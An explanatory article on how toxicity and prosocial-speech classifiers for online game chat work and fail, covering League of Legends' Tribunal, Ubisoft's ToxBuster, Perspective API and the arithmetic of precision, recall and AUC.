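# Toxicity detection in online games and the Perspective API: lessons for classifiers of prosocial speech

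## What do toxicity classifiers and prosocial classifiers do?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually a chat message or a comment, for how abusive or disruptive people would find it. Game companies and comment platforms have used toxicity classifiers since the early 2010s. The best-known general-purpose one is Perspective API, a free service that Google's unit Jigsaw opened in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Prosocial classifiers are newer and work in the same way, but they detect messages that help, encourage, thank or include other people. *Self-Anchored Attention Model for Sample-Efficient Classification of Prosocial Text Chat* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built on chat from the shooter Call of Duty as the first automated system of its kind for games.

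Suppose four players in a team shooter each type a message. One writes "thanks for the revive". Another writes "brb, door". A third writes "uninstall the game, you're worthless". The fourth, who has watched a newcomer die three times in the same spot, writes "reload behind the wall, idiot, they can see you there". A toxicity classifier should score the thanks and the door message low, and the two messages with insults high. A prosocial classifier should score the thanks high, and the door message and the order to uninstall low. The door message should score low on both, so a low toxicity score doesn't show that a message is kind.

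The advice to the newcomer is harder to classify because it is both useful and insulting. Li and colleagues told their annotators to label mixtures of prosocial and toxic chat "unclear", and then merged "unclear" with "not prosocial" for training. *Prosocial Behavior Detection in Player Game Chat* (Kocielnik, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same collaboration between Caltech and the publisher Activision, excludes chat that is toxic to the player's own team. Someone building a different classifier could reasonably count good advice as prosocial however rude it is, and the same line would then score high on both scales.

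Some evidence suggests that the toxicity and prosociality scales measure different things. In *Conversations Gone Alright*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of Reddit conversations, asked which was more prosocial, and checked how well various automatic measures agreed with their choices. On a correlation scale from -1 to 1, the share of replies that Perspective scored as non-toxic reached 0.34, compared with 0.54 for the number of compliments and 0.62 for the number of links to educational sites. Two other results weaken this evidence. The number of replies alone reached 0.60, so annotators may partly have been picking the longer conversation, and expressions of gratitude did no better than the absence of toxicity.

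### Toxicity, griefing and prosocial speech

Most researchers would accept a loose definition of toxicity as speech or conduct that others find abusive or disruptive, but they agree on little else. *culturally justified hate* (2024) lists taxonomies of toxic play with three to ten categories. *Defining toxicity in multiplayer online games* (Kordyaka, Karaosmanoglu and Laato, 2025) reviews the literature and proposes a definition with two conditions: other players perceive the act as disruptive, and the game does not require it. Shooting an opponent in a shooter is therefore not toxic, even if it annoys the opponent, because the game requires it. The definition covers speech and behaviour as well as text, and acts against opponents as well as teammates. Perspective's developers defined toxicity more narrowly, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion.

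Much toxic play never appears in chat. In League of Legends, a team battle game, players could report one another for "intentional feeding", which means letting the other side kill your character on purpose. A text-only classifier can't detect this. The Fair Play Alliance, a games industry group, prefers the term "disruptive behaviour" to "toxicity" when the aim is to fix the problem. It argues that some disruptions are innocent and some are the developers' fault, through poor design or badly matched players.

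Griefing is narrower than toxicity and depends on the player's intention. *Deception in video games*, a study of forum posts and interviews, defines it as play intended to cause grief to other players, so two players can type the same words or take the same loot and only one of them may be griefing. Researchers often use griefing, trolling and toxic behaviour interchangeably, which *Transgressive play or playful transgressions* criticises because the concepts are not equivalent. For example, a player who loses their temper can be toxic without griefing. Griefing is also hard for an observer to identify. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, point out that customs differ from game to game and that griefers themselves may not recognise what they did as griefing. They cite earlier work by Foo and Koivisto that distinguishes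 "greed play" from griefing, because the greedy player usually wants to win and the disruption is a side effect.

Prosocial speech raises the same difficulty about intention, and psychologists have not resolved it. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed 273 articles on these subjects in four psychology journals and found that only 70 gave a relevant definition. The existing definitions conflict. Definitions based on intention include privately praying for a sick friend and giving bad advice in good faith. Definitions based on the effect on others probably exclude the prayer but include flattering a boss to get promoted, since the boss enjoys it. Whether the helper gives something up matters mainly for the related idea of altruism, which some economists and biologists limit to acts that require such a sacrifice. That requirement would exclude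 nearly all friendly game chat, because typing "nice shot" takes almost no effort. Other researchers count whatever a society approves of, which could include hostility towards outsiders.

Chat logs record words but not intentions or effects, which is a problem for anyone building a classifier. Pfattheicher and colleagues advise researchers to match their measurements to their definition, so anyone who defines prosocial behaviour by intention must measure intention. Kocielnik and colleagues changed their definition from intended benefit to actual benefit. This helped make the labels more consistent, but the annotators still had only the chat and had to infer the benefit from it, much as they would have inferred the intention.

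### From a message to an action

Both kinds of classifier go through the same steps, beginning with collecting text, and the way text is collected affects which kinds of speech end up in the data. Li and colleagues sampled a week of Call of Duty chat from December 2023, in which the median message was two words long. Because the messages were so short, they joined everything one player typed in a match into a single item and kept only players who had typed more than ten words. They used keywords such as "invite" and "help" to find chats likely to be prosocial. They also discarded chats in which the game's own filter had replaced a toxic word with asterisks, which probably removed many of the cases where help and insult occur together.

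Next, annotators label the items. Two people independently labelled each of the 960 items in that dataset, then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.755 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree. Labels can also come from a game's players or from a language model. Blackburn and Kwak used the votes of League of Legends players who had reviewed other players' cases and voted to punish or pardon them. Kocielnik and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label 10,000 items.

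Training then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns what annotators called toxic or prosocial, including their mistakes. It gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone has to set the threshold above which a message counts as toxic or prosocial. Bao and colleagues, for instance, set thresholds on Perspective's scores of 0.5 for toxic replies and 0.8 for highly toxic ones. A moderator or an automatic rule then acts on the result.

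### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 messages of which 100 are toxic. A classifier catches 80 of the toxic messages and wrongly flags 200 others.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,700 | 9,720 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic messages that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic, 80 out of 280, or about 29 percent. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier flags only 2 percent of harmless messages. Accuracy is a misleading measure in this case because the classifier labels about 97.8 percent of all messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would label about 99 percent correctly.

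The low precision comes largely from the base rate, meaning how common the category is in the data, which here is 1 percent. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *r* and *f* unchanged, raising the base rate to 10 percent increases the same classifier's precision from 29 to about 81 percent. A test set in which toxic messages are far more common than in real chat will therefore overstate the classifier's precision there.

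Prosocial classifiers also lose precision when the speech they detect is rarer, though their base rates are higher. Of Li and colleagues' 960 items, which were selected partly by keyword, 53 percent were prosocial. Kocielnik and colleagues later labelled 10,000 items from another Call of Duty title under a revised definition, and 27 percent were prosocial. A classifier that catches 80 percent of prosocial items and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest would have a precision of about 82 percent on data like the first set and 60 percent on data like the second.

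Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Li and colleagues' model could reach roughly 90 percent precision with 30 to 40 percent recall, or roughly 80 percent precision with 60 to 80 percent recall. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The messages in the table form 990,000 pairs of one toxic and one harmless message. In 776,000 of them, the toxic message is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it, so the AUC is at least 0.78. It could be as high as 0.996, depending on how the messages on each side of the threshold are ranked. A toxicity classifier can therefore have an almost perfect AUC and a precision of only 29 percent, so the AUC alone is a poor guide to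 how many of its flags will be wrong.

Calibration is another separate property. People tend to read a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that an item belongs to the category, which is correct only if about 80 percent of the items with that score do belong to it. Kocielnik and colleagues compared BERT, a neural language model, with a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model. BERT ranked items better, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.77, but its scores differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.10 on average, against 0.035 for the support vector machine. Calibration also tends to fail when the base rate shifts. Scores that are calibrated where half the items are prosocial will usually be too high where only a quarter are.

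### What the score is for

Whether 29 percent precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If each flag automatically leads to a suspension, an operator using the classifier in the table punishes players for 200 harmless messages in every 10,000. Large games produce far more chat than that. Kocielnik and colleagues collected more than 3 million chat records, each covering one player in one match, from one week and only some modes of one game. Wrongly flagging 2 percent of 3 million records would mean about 60,000 false accusations. An operator who wants to punish players therefore needs a much higher threshold, or people to check the flags.

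A mistaken warning does less harm, since it only briefly delays and perhaps annoys an innocent sender, so a lower threshold may be worth it. Hiding a message falls somewhere between the two. A wrong flag hides a harmless message, possibly a callout the team needed to win the round, and a missed insult reaches its target.

Platforms can rank comments by classifier score without setting a threshold. Bao and colleagues propose that platforms move up the early comments most likely to lead to good conversations. Only the order of the scores matters for this, so a badly calibrated classifier can still work. Developers of language models also use scores to filter training data, deleting text that scores above some toxicity threshold before the model learns from it. The people who wrote the deleted text aren't told, so they have no occasion to appeal. If most of the wrongly flagged text reflects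 one group's way of speaking, the model learns less of that speech.

Prosocial classifiers can also be used to reward players. Li and colleagues suggest in-game currency, experience points or cosmetic items for players whose chat scores well, and prompts for players whose chat seldom does. Players are less likely to report errors in rewards than wrongful suspensions. A player who gets a bonus for a sarcastic "good game" has little reason to complain, and one whose help went unnoticed may never know that a reward was available. Kocielnik and colleagues judged it worse to reward the wrong player than to miss a helpful one, and refined their definition with a precision target above 95 percent.

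## How did League of Legends turn player reports into training data?

Online games first dealt with abusive players through game masters, administrators who could punish them directly. Blackburn and Kwak call this approach accurate and decisive, but it doesn't work with tens of millions of players. Complaints about toxic players already made up about a quarter of support calls to online game companies. Studios therefore let players report one another and punished anyone who collected enough reports.

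Counting reports is easy, but a report shows only that someone was annoyed. Dota 2, a team battle game made by Valve, automatically muted players for a while after they received enough reports for abusive communication. Valve claimed a significant drop in abuse, but players said that the abuse continued and that some people were filing reports to get innocent players muted. Reports are also less reliable after a loss, because the losing team looks for someone to blame. League of Legends had a report category for unskilled players, but players knew that it carried no punishment, so an angry teammate might accuse a beginner of intentional feeding instead.

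A League of Legends match has two teams of five, often strangers, and lasts 20 to 50 minutes, which is a long time to spend with a hostile teammate. Players could already report each other, and in May 2011 the developer, Riot Games, added a second stage called the Tribunal, in which other players judged those who had been reported.

### How the Tribunal worked

After a match, players could report someone under one of ten categories and add a short comment. The categories were assisting the enemy team, intentional feeding, offensive language, verbal abuse, negative attitude, an inappropriate name, spamming, lack of skill, refusing to communicate, and leaving the game. Blackburn and Kwak found no Tribunal cases for lack of skill, refusing to communicate, or leaving, and believed Riot had excluded those categories on purpose. By their account, a player went before the Tribunal only after hundreds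 of reports over dozens of matches. Riot then randomly selected up to five of the reported matches and combined them into one case.

*Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) describes the reviewing first-hand, since Kou judged more than 1,200 cases for the study. Any player who had reached level 20 out of 30 could judge up to 20 cases a day. For each match, reviewers saw the result, the scoreboard, the full chat log, and the reports with their comments. They didn't see the players' names, who was friends with whom, or the chat from the lobby before the match, where, according to one player on Riot's forum, about half of the bad behaviour began. Reviewers voted to punish or pardon, or skipped the case. Riot set a minimum time for each decision to discourage mindless clicking.

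A majority vote decided each case. Reviewers could later look up the verdict and whether the majority had been ordinary, strong or overwhelming, though Riot never disclosed the thresholds. A punished player received a suspension, which lasted one day for a first offence, and a link to a "reform card" that showed the case. Riot at first paid reviewers a little in-game currency for voting with the majority. It later dropped the payment but kept an accuracy score and a ranking. Kou and Gui explain in *When Code Governs Community* that a vote counted as correct if it matched the majority. A reviewer who wanted a high ranking therefore did best to vote as they expected the others to, even when the others seemed wrong.

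Riot deliberately left its rules vague, so in practice the Tribunal's votes defined toxicity in League of Legends. Riot told players to support their team and show grace in defeat, but not which acts would break the rules. One of the Tribunal's designers told Kou and Nardi that Riot also used the system to find out what behaviour players considered appropriate.

Jeffrey Lin, the neuroscientist who led Riot's work on player behaviour, told the Game Developers Conference in March 2013 that players had cast 105 million votes, according to *GDC*, a summary of the talk (Cummings, 2013). He also said that the Tribunal agreed with Riot's own staff about 80 percent of the time, and that the staff were more severe. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two judges who each punished 70 percent of cases at random would agree on 58 percent. MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm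 to Solve Online Abuse* (2015) reports 98 percent agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure unless Riot had changed which cases it checked or how it counted.

### Predicting the verdicts

In April 2013 Blackburn and Kwak downloaded every available Tribunal case from North America, Western Europe and South Korea. The 1.46 million cases covered 6 million matches and 10.9 million reports. To test whether a program could predict the Tribunal's verdict from the material the reviewers had seen, they turned each case into a list of numbers, or features, of three kinds.

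Performance features covered kills, deaths, damage, gold and time played, for the accused and for the other players. One of them is a standard measure of how well someone played:

KDA = (kills + assists) / (deaths + 1).

A player with 4 kills, 6 assists and 9 deaths has a KDA of 1. Report features included the number of reports from teammates and from opponents, and how many came with a comment. Chat features included the number of messages and their emotional tone.

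To measure tone, Blackburn and Kwak used a list of 1,034 English words that volunteers had rated from 1 to 9 for how unpleasant or pleasant they were, a quality that psychologists call valence. The valence of a text is the average rating of its words:

*v* = Σ *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *f*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the rating of word *i* and *f*ᵢ is the number of times it appears. Suppose the ratings are 8 for "win", 6 for "team" and 2 for "stupid". A player who types "win" once, "team" once and "stupid" twice has a valence of (8 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 4.5. Words that aren't on the list have no effect, and neither does word order, so "we will never win" gets full credit for "win".

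Punished and pardoned players differed very little on this measure, averaging 5.725 and 5.779 respectively. The difference came mainly from pardoned players' more positive scores, and less from any tendency of punished players towards very negative ones.

Blackburn and Kwak trained a random forest on the features. This model builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. They tested each group of features separately and then all together. The table gives the AUC for predicting the verdict and for identifying cases in which an overwhelming majority voted to pardon or punish.

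| Features | Punish or pardon | Overwhelming pardon | Overwhelming punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reports | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Chat | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For the basic verdict, the three groups did equally well, although there were 364 performance features, 60 chat features and only 28 report features. (Blackburn and Kwak give the total as 534, but these add up to 452.) Combining the groups worked better than using any one alone, so each must have held some information that the others lacked. The most informative feature in the full model was the valence of the accused player's messages, followed by the number of teammates who had reported the player for verbal abuse. The number of messages the accused had sent also ranked high, so the model relied partly on how much people talked.

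Clear pardons were the easiest cases to identify. Chat was the best single predictor of them but the worst predictor of clear punishments, which reports predicted best. Blackburn and Kwak infer that reviewers needed the context in the chat to pardon someone, but punished partly on the basis of the number and type of reports. That is plausible, but the model shows only which features go with which verdicts, and they planned interviews to find out how reviewers decided.

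Training on cases decided by overwhelming majorities also gave the best results on every kind of case, including close ones, while training on cases decided by narrow majorities did much worse. Blackburn and Kwak therefore suggested leaving clear cases to software and close ones to people. They cared most about recognizing players who should be pardoned, because a wrongly punished player may quit the game, whereas a wrongly pardoned one who keeps misbehaving will probably return to the Tribunal.

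The researchers also tested the model trained on North American cases on cases from Western Europe. It predicted European verdicts less accurately than American ones, but identified overwhelming pardons about equally well. Although the word ratings came from Americans, European players used enough English that fewer than 1 percent of cases lacked a rated word. The Korean chat logs contained almost no English words, so the valence features were useless there.

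### What the model learned

An AUC of 0.80 means that the model ranked the punished case higher in 80 percent of pairs of one punished and one pardoned case. In their summary, Blackburn and Kwak come close to equating this with being right about 80 percent of cases, but the two differ because accuracy also depends on the threshold and on how many of the accused the Tribunal punished.

The mistake matters because Blackburn and Kwak compared their result with the Tribunal's 80 percent agreement with Riot's staff and concluded that the model could replace the reviewers with "no real sacrifice in accuracy". But the model predicted the reviewers' verdicts, not the staff's. Even if it had matched the reviewers in 80 percent of cases, and the reviewers had matched the staff in 80 percent, it would have agreed with the staff in only 68 percent if the two sets of disagreements were independent.

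Blackburn and Kwak estimated from Riot's published totals that each case received about 188 votes, though dividing the 105 million votes by the 1.46 million cases they collected gives about 72. Either figure is far higher than the two annotators per item in the Call of Duty dataset described earlier. Having many votes per case reduces the effect of individual reviewers' quirks but doesn't correct a bias that most reviewers share.

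The reviewers probably shared some biases because they were volunteers, experienced players who cared enough about other people's conduct to read chat logs in their free time. They may have been stricter than the average player, or more used to insults. They also saw the reports before voting, which is another likely source of shared bias. Cases with many reports were more likely to end in punishment, perhaps because the worst offenders attract the most reports, or because a long list of accusations swayed the reviewers. The verdicts don't show which explanation is right, and a model trained on them learns to treat reports as evidence of guilt either way.

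The cases were also unusual because everyone before the Tribunal had already drawn many reports. The model learned to tell punished players from pardoned ones within that group, but it had no examples of players whom nobody had reported. Running it on all League of Legends matches would mean applying it to a population unlike its training data, with a far lower base rate of toxicity.

### When the chat turns hostile

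Blackburn and Kwak's model treated each case as a whole, while *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game* (Kwak and Blackburn, 2014) looked at when in a match the abuse appears. Using chat from 590,311 North American cases, Kwak and Blackburn compared 24 million messages from accused players, whom they call toxic, with 33 million from "typical" players. The typical players came from the opposing team in matches where nobody on that team had reported the accused. Teammates would have made a poor comparison because they were often reacting to the abuse.

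Typical players did relatively more of their chatting at the start of a match, when people wish each other luck and share plans. Accused players chatted relatively less at first, then relatively more until the last stage, when typical players returned to friendly messages such as "gg" ("good game").

Kwak and Blackburn listed the 1,000 most common two-word phrases for accused players and for ordinary players, then kept those on only one list. Of the 252 phrases only on the accused players' list, 209 (about 83 percent) peaked late in the match, probably because players often can't tell that they are losing until then. Many of these phrases were insults or calls to report a teammate. One common swearword appeared on both groups' lists of single words, so a filter that blocked it would have caught many ordinary players.

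Kwak and Blackburn also tracked the 30 most common words at each point in the match. Smileys and "sorry" stayed in use among typical players but hardly appeared among the accused. Words for coordinating play, such as "ward" and "omw" ("on my way"), and praise such as "gj" ("good job"), dropped out of the accused players' list much earlier than out of the typical players' list. Kwak and Blackburn describe this as a "phase transition" in which toxic players start out like everyone else and at some point stop cooperating, apologising and praising.

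This goes somewhat further than the data. A word can drop out of the top 30 because insults outrank it, even if players still type it. The counts also pool many thousands of people, so a gradual change in the group could come from individuals snapping suddenly at different moments or from players slowly growing more irritable. Still, the timing suggests that software might warn a player before the worst abuse begins, and that a loss of friendly words could be one sign that it is coming.

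### From votes to instant feedback

Riot took the Tribunal offline in spring 2014, saying it needed an upgrade. Kotaku's *League Of Legends Is Bringing Back An Old System To Deal With Jerks* (2015) lists the reasons Lin later gave. He said that reviewers leaned towards punishment because they saw only examples of bad behaviour, and that the process was too slow to teach offenders anything. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports that a reform card could take two weeks to a month to arrive. Lin also said the Tribunal worked only in English, which is puzzling because Blackburn and Kwak had collected 220,614 cases from the Korean Tribunal.

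League of Legends already had automated penalties by then. In Surrender at 20's *Red Post Collection* (2014), Lin acknowledges that staff did not review every automatic chat restriction. He adds that when a restricted player stopped typing altogether, there was sometimes too little data to tell whether the player had improved.

Riot Games' *New player reform system heads into testing* (2015) describes a faster system that Riot began testing in North America on 19 May 2015. After teammates or opponents report a player, the system checks that the reports aren't false and decides whether the behaviour deserves punishment under "community-driven standards". It then emails the player a reform card showing the penalty and only the player's own chat messages. The test covered only verbal harassment, including racism, sexism, homophobia and death threats. The system issued two-week or permanent bans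 within fifteen minutes of the end of the match. Riot's staff planned to review the first few thousand cases by hand.

The community's standards came largely from the Tribunal. Riot applied machine learning to about 100 million votes to find the words and behaviours that players rejected, according to SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015). GamesIndustry.biz's *Homophobia, sexism, racism reduced to 2% of League of Legends matches* reports that the system based its response on how players had voted in comparable cases. This was roughly what Blackburn and Kwak had proposed, except that Tribunal reviewers had judged up to five matches from someone with a long record of reports, while the new system could ban a player within minutes of a single match.

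To guard against mistakes, Riot also checked how accurate each reporter's earlier reports had been. Lin told MIT Technology Review that the combined checks kept false positives to 1 in 5,000, but he didn't say what the rate was measured against. If he meant that one punishment in 5,000 was wrong, the system was very precise. If he meant that one innocent player in 5,000 was punished, judging all 27 million daily players could wrongly punish as many as 5,400 people a day. Riot credited the faster feedback with large improvements in behaviour, but its figures for those improvements need to be examined separately.

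### What the players lost

Many players disliked the change. Kou and Gui searched Riot's forums for threads about the Tribunal and found 159 posted after the switch to automation. Of these, 117 asked Riot to let players judge again. The search term favours people who missed the Tribunal, so the proportion is weak evidence of what players in general thought. Critics in the threads complained that software matched words without understanding context, that Riot no longer explained how it reached its decisions, and that a malicious player could ruin match after match and escape punishment by staying silent.

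Comments under Riot's announcement illustrated the complaint about context. One player argued that "gg easy", which contains no rude word, infuriates a beaten opponent more than a slur does. Another asked how the system would treat a joking death threat that ended in a smiley. Blackburn and Kwak had foreseen that players might also switch to sarcastic praise. A Tribunal reviewer reading the whole conversation had at least some chance of telling a joke from an insult.

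Ehrett, in *Judge Not, Lest Ye Be Judged?*, argues that the Tribunal also influenced the players who served as judges. Judging others made them think about what acceptable behaviour was, which gave them a reason to behave well themselves. On this view, judging spread the community's standards among the judges, an effect that a faster or more accurate program can't replace. Kou and Nardi's study offers some support. They found players debating on the forums whether leaving a match is ever justified, and posting their own reform cards to ask whether they really had been toxic. But the players who joined those debates may have cared about good conduct already, and Ehrett gives no data on whether people behaved better after they became judges.

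Players questioned the Tribunal's efficiency or its judges' sense of responsibility in 24 of the 161 threads that Kou and Gui collected from the period when it was running. *League of Legends’ Tribunal “Probably Isn’t Coming Back” Anytime Soon* reports that Riot's Ben Forbes later told players the system had been slow and at times "wildly inaccurate", though he also granted that it had given players a sense of influence that Riot had not replaced. Kou and Gui suggest leaving clear cases to software and borderline ones to people, as Blackburn and Kwak had recommended. This would have kept some players involved and continued to supply new verdicts on the hardest cases.

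Without new verdicts, a model trained on Tribunal votes slowly goes out of date as players invent new insults and disguise old ones. Caltech's *Taming the System* describes how Riot's later models learn from player reports matched with what happened in the game. These reports are plentiful and current, but they come from people who were in the match and may have just lost it. The Tribunal's second stage was meant to correct that weakness. Players regained a limited vote in May 2026. *Patch 26.10 Lets League of Legends Players End Ruined Games Early* (David, 2026) reports that a team can now vote to end a severely griefed match without losing ranking points.

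## How do game companies detect toxicity in text and voice chat now?

Riot's automated system judged players' typed chat after a match, and only if someone had reported them. Companies now also run classifiers on unreported chat and on speech, partly because moderators can't keep up with reports. *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined a week of player reports from Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II in February 2023. Moderators reviewed about 14 percent of the reports and found that about 8 percent of those needed action, so roughly one report in 90 led to action by a moderator. Reports of offensive text chat also waited a long time for review.

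### Why game chat is hard to classify

Game chat messages contain very little text for a classifier to analyze. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, compared chat from three games with comments on news sites. A line of chat averaged 3.2 words in the shooter Rainbow Six Siege, 4.0 in the melee game For Honor and 2.4 in Dota 2, while a news comment averaged 55. Many of the words in game chat are slang, abbreviations, character names or typos, which rarely appear in the training data of a model trained on ordinary prose.

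Violent words often have innocent meanings in a game. "Kill him, he's on the roof" would alarm the moderator of a newspaper's comment section, but in a shooter it is a useful message to a teammate. Yang and colleagues warn that their model, which was trained on game chat, may score a phrase as neutral even if people would take it as a threat in everyday life.

Whether a message is toxic also depends on what came before it. In *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an annotator labelled every message in 300 matches of Dota 2 and 200 of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, and noted whether each toxic message would have been toxic on its own. This was true of half the toxic messages in Dota 2, but only 11 percent of those in Call of Duty. Both figures depend on the labelling rules. The researchers counted calling someone bad at the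 game as toxic only if a player kept doing it, so such a taunt could be toxic only because of earlier messages. They also left out Call of Duty matches with fewer than ten messages, which offer less context.

A text classifier misses some of the context when players also speak. The Call of Duty players used voice chat as well as text, but Schurger-Foy and colleagues had only the text. They trained a language model further on millions of unlabelled game messages so that it would learn the slang. This improved its results on Dota 2 but helped much less on Call of Duty, which they attribute largely to the missing speech.

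These difficulties affect general tools such as Perspective. Yang and colleagues ran Perspective on their four datasets and treated scores of 0.7 or more as toxic. It caught 61 percent of the toxic news comments, but only 38 percent of the toxic lines in For Honor, 24 percent in Siege and 1 percent in Dota 2. They left out about 13 percent of chat lines because Perspective returned an error for unsupported languages.

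The test was somewhat unfair to Perspective. Ubisoft's annotators counted spam as toxic, and it made up 36 percent of the toxic lines in Siege, although spam need not be rude. The Dota 2 result is also suspicious. Only 11 percent of the lines that Perspective flagged there were toxic, compared with 24 percent of all lines, so a random selection of lines would have been toxic more often. Slang can explain why a tool misses abuse, but it doesn't easily explain why Perspective's flags were less accurate than chance. Part of the cause may be that the researchers had split up and relabelled an older dataset.

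### ToxBuster, Ubisoft's text classifier

Yang and colleagues built ToxBuster at the publisher Ubisoft. The system dates from 2023, but they describe how it works in unusual detail. Three annotators reviewed each of about 195,000 chat lines from Siege and For Honor and marked the toxic words in eight categories, including threats, insults, hate and spam. The researchers chose many of the matches because they had a lot of chat or a reported player, so toxic lines were probably more common than in ordinary play.

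ToxBuster is based on BERT, the same language model that Kocielnik and colleagues later tried on prosocial chat, and predicts a category for every word in the current line. It places earlier lines from the match before the current one to provide context. For example, "Same guy as always" is harmless as an answer to "who's defending?" but a jab as an answer to "who lost us that round?". BERT can read at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so ToxBuster drops the oldest lines when the text exceeds that limit.

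The model also receives information about the speakers. BERT represents each token as a list of numbers that combines the token's identity and position. ToxBuster adds numbers for the player who typed it, that player's team, and whether the line went to the team or to everyone. Players are numbered relative to the current speaker, who is always player 0 on team 0. Teammates get the next numbers in order of how recently they typed, and in a five-a-side match the opponent who typed most recently is player 5. This lets the model learn patterns such as a reply to an opponent's insult without any other information about the individual players.

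Yang and colleagues used the Siege data to test how much each part contributed. The percentages are averages over all categories, including harmless lines, weighted by how common each category is.

| What the model receives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current line only | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Plus the speaker's earlier lines | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Plus the team's lines | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Plus lines sent to everyone | 81.6 | 82.2 |
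| Plus lines sent to everyone, with speaker data | 83.0 | 83.6 |

Removing the speaker data lowered precision by 1.4 points, and removing the chat history as well lowered it by another 4.4. Most of the benefit from speaker data came from knowing which player typed each line; knowing only the team added almost nothing. History and speaker data made little difference on Dota 2 chat or news comments. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because of how those datasets were made, since the people who labelled the news comments hadn't considered the context.

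More context can make a classifier worse. Schurger-Foy and colleagues' model did better when it saw only the current player's earlier messages than when it saw everyone's. They suggest that 100 labelled matches per game were too few for the model to learn how players' messages relate to one another. ToxBuster had about 800 labelled matches for Siege and 3,200 for For Honor.

ToxBuster's recall of 83.6 percent includes harmless lines, which are the majority and the easiest to get right, while Perspective's 24 percent appears to cover toxic lines only. For a closer comparison, ToxBuster's average recall over the eight toxic categories, weighted by their number of lines, is about 61 percent. That is still two and a half times Perspective's figure, even though it counts a toxic line as detected only if ToxBuster also chose the right category.

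Scores depended heavily on the source of the training data. A version trained on news comments scored 67 out of 100 on Siege chat, while one trained on Siege scored 85. The Siege version scored 89 on For Honor, almost as high as the 90 of the version trained on that game.

Yang and colleagues also read 100 false positives and 100 false negatives. Only a quarter of the false positives were clearly harmless. The rest mostly contained sexual remarks or mentions of racial groups that a moderator might well have wanted to see, so some of the model's apparent mistakes came from questionable labels. Misspellings accounted for 65 percent of the toxic lines the model missed, and players can easily misspell words on purpose.

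### What the 82 percent means

Yang and colleagues also applied ToxBuster to a week of Siege chat, at a high threshold that gave 90.0 percent precision. It flagged 82.1 percent of the players whom others had reported for their chat. They present this as evidence that software could handle the obvious cases and leave the unclear ones to moderators.

However, ToxBuster also flagged 26.4 percent of the players whom nobody had reported for chat. Only 5.5 percent of players had a chat report against them, so about 85 percent of the players it flagged had none. Many of these players may still have been abusive, because players often leave abuse unreported and Siege allowed only one reason per report. A player whose teammate insulted and sabotaged them, for example, might have reported only the sabotage.

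The 90.0 percent precision also applies to chat lines, not to players. At that threshold the model flagged 5.4 percent of chat lines, and if a tenth of those flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 0.5 percent of all lines. Someone who types 100 harmless lines in a week would have roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. An operator who punishes players after a single flag would punish many who wrote nothing toxic, especially those who chat a lot.

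Many of the flags were probably for spam. At 90 percent precision, ToxBuster caught 67 percent of the spam in the labelled Siege data but only 14 percent of the hate and harassment, 1 percent of the insults and 0.3 percent of the threats. Spam is repetitive and easy to recognise with confidence, so a strict threshold still catches most of it but misses most of the abuse.

For players without chat reports, Yang and colleagues considered a stricter cut-off of five flagged lines per match, because players with more than three chat reports averaged about that many. They say this would identify about 6 percent of unreported toxic players, but it's unclear whether they mean 6 percent of all players without chat reports or only of those the model had flagged. They conclude that ToxBuster can't replace human moderators, and that it isn't suitable for fully automated moderation unless it keeps learning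 from new examples.

### One model for several games and languages

Ubisoft at first trained a separate ToxBuster for each game, which became hard to maintain as more games adopted it. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025), in *Unified Game Moderation*, replaced the separate models with one that reads a special token naming the game before it reads the chat. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

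F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The separate models had an average F1 of 40.8 percent and the single model 43.2 percent, with every category weighted equally so that rare ones such as extremism count as much as harmless chat. Pooling the two games' data without the token gave 42.5 percent, so most of the small gain came from having more data. The single model did almost as well when the researchers withheld the name of the game.

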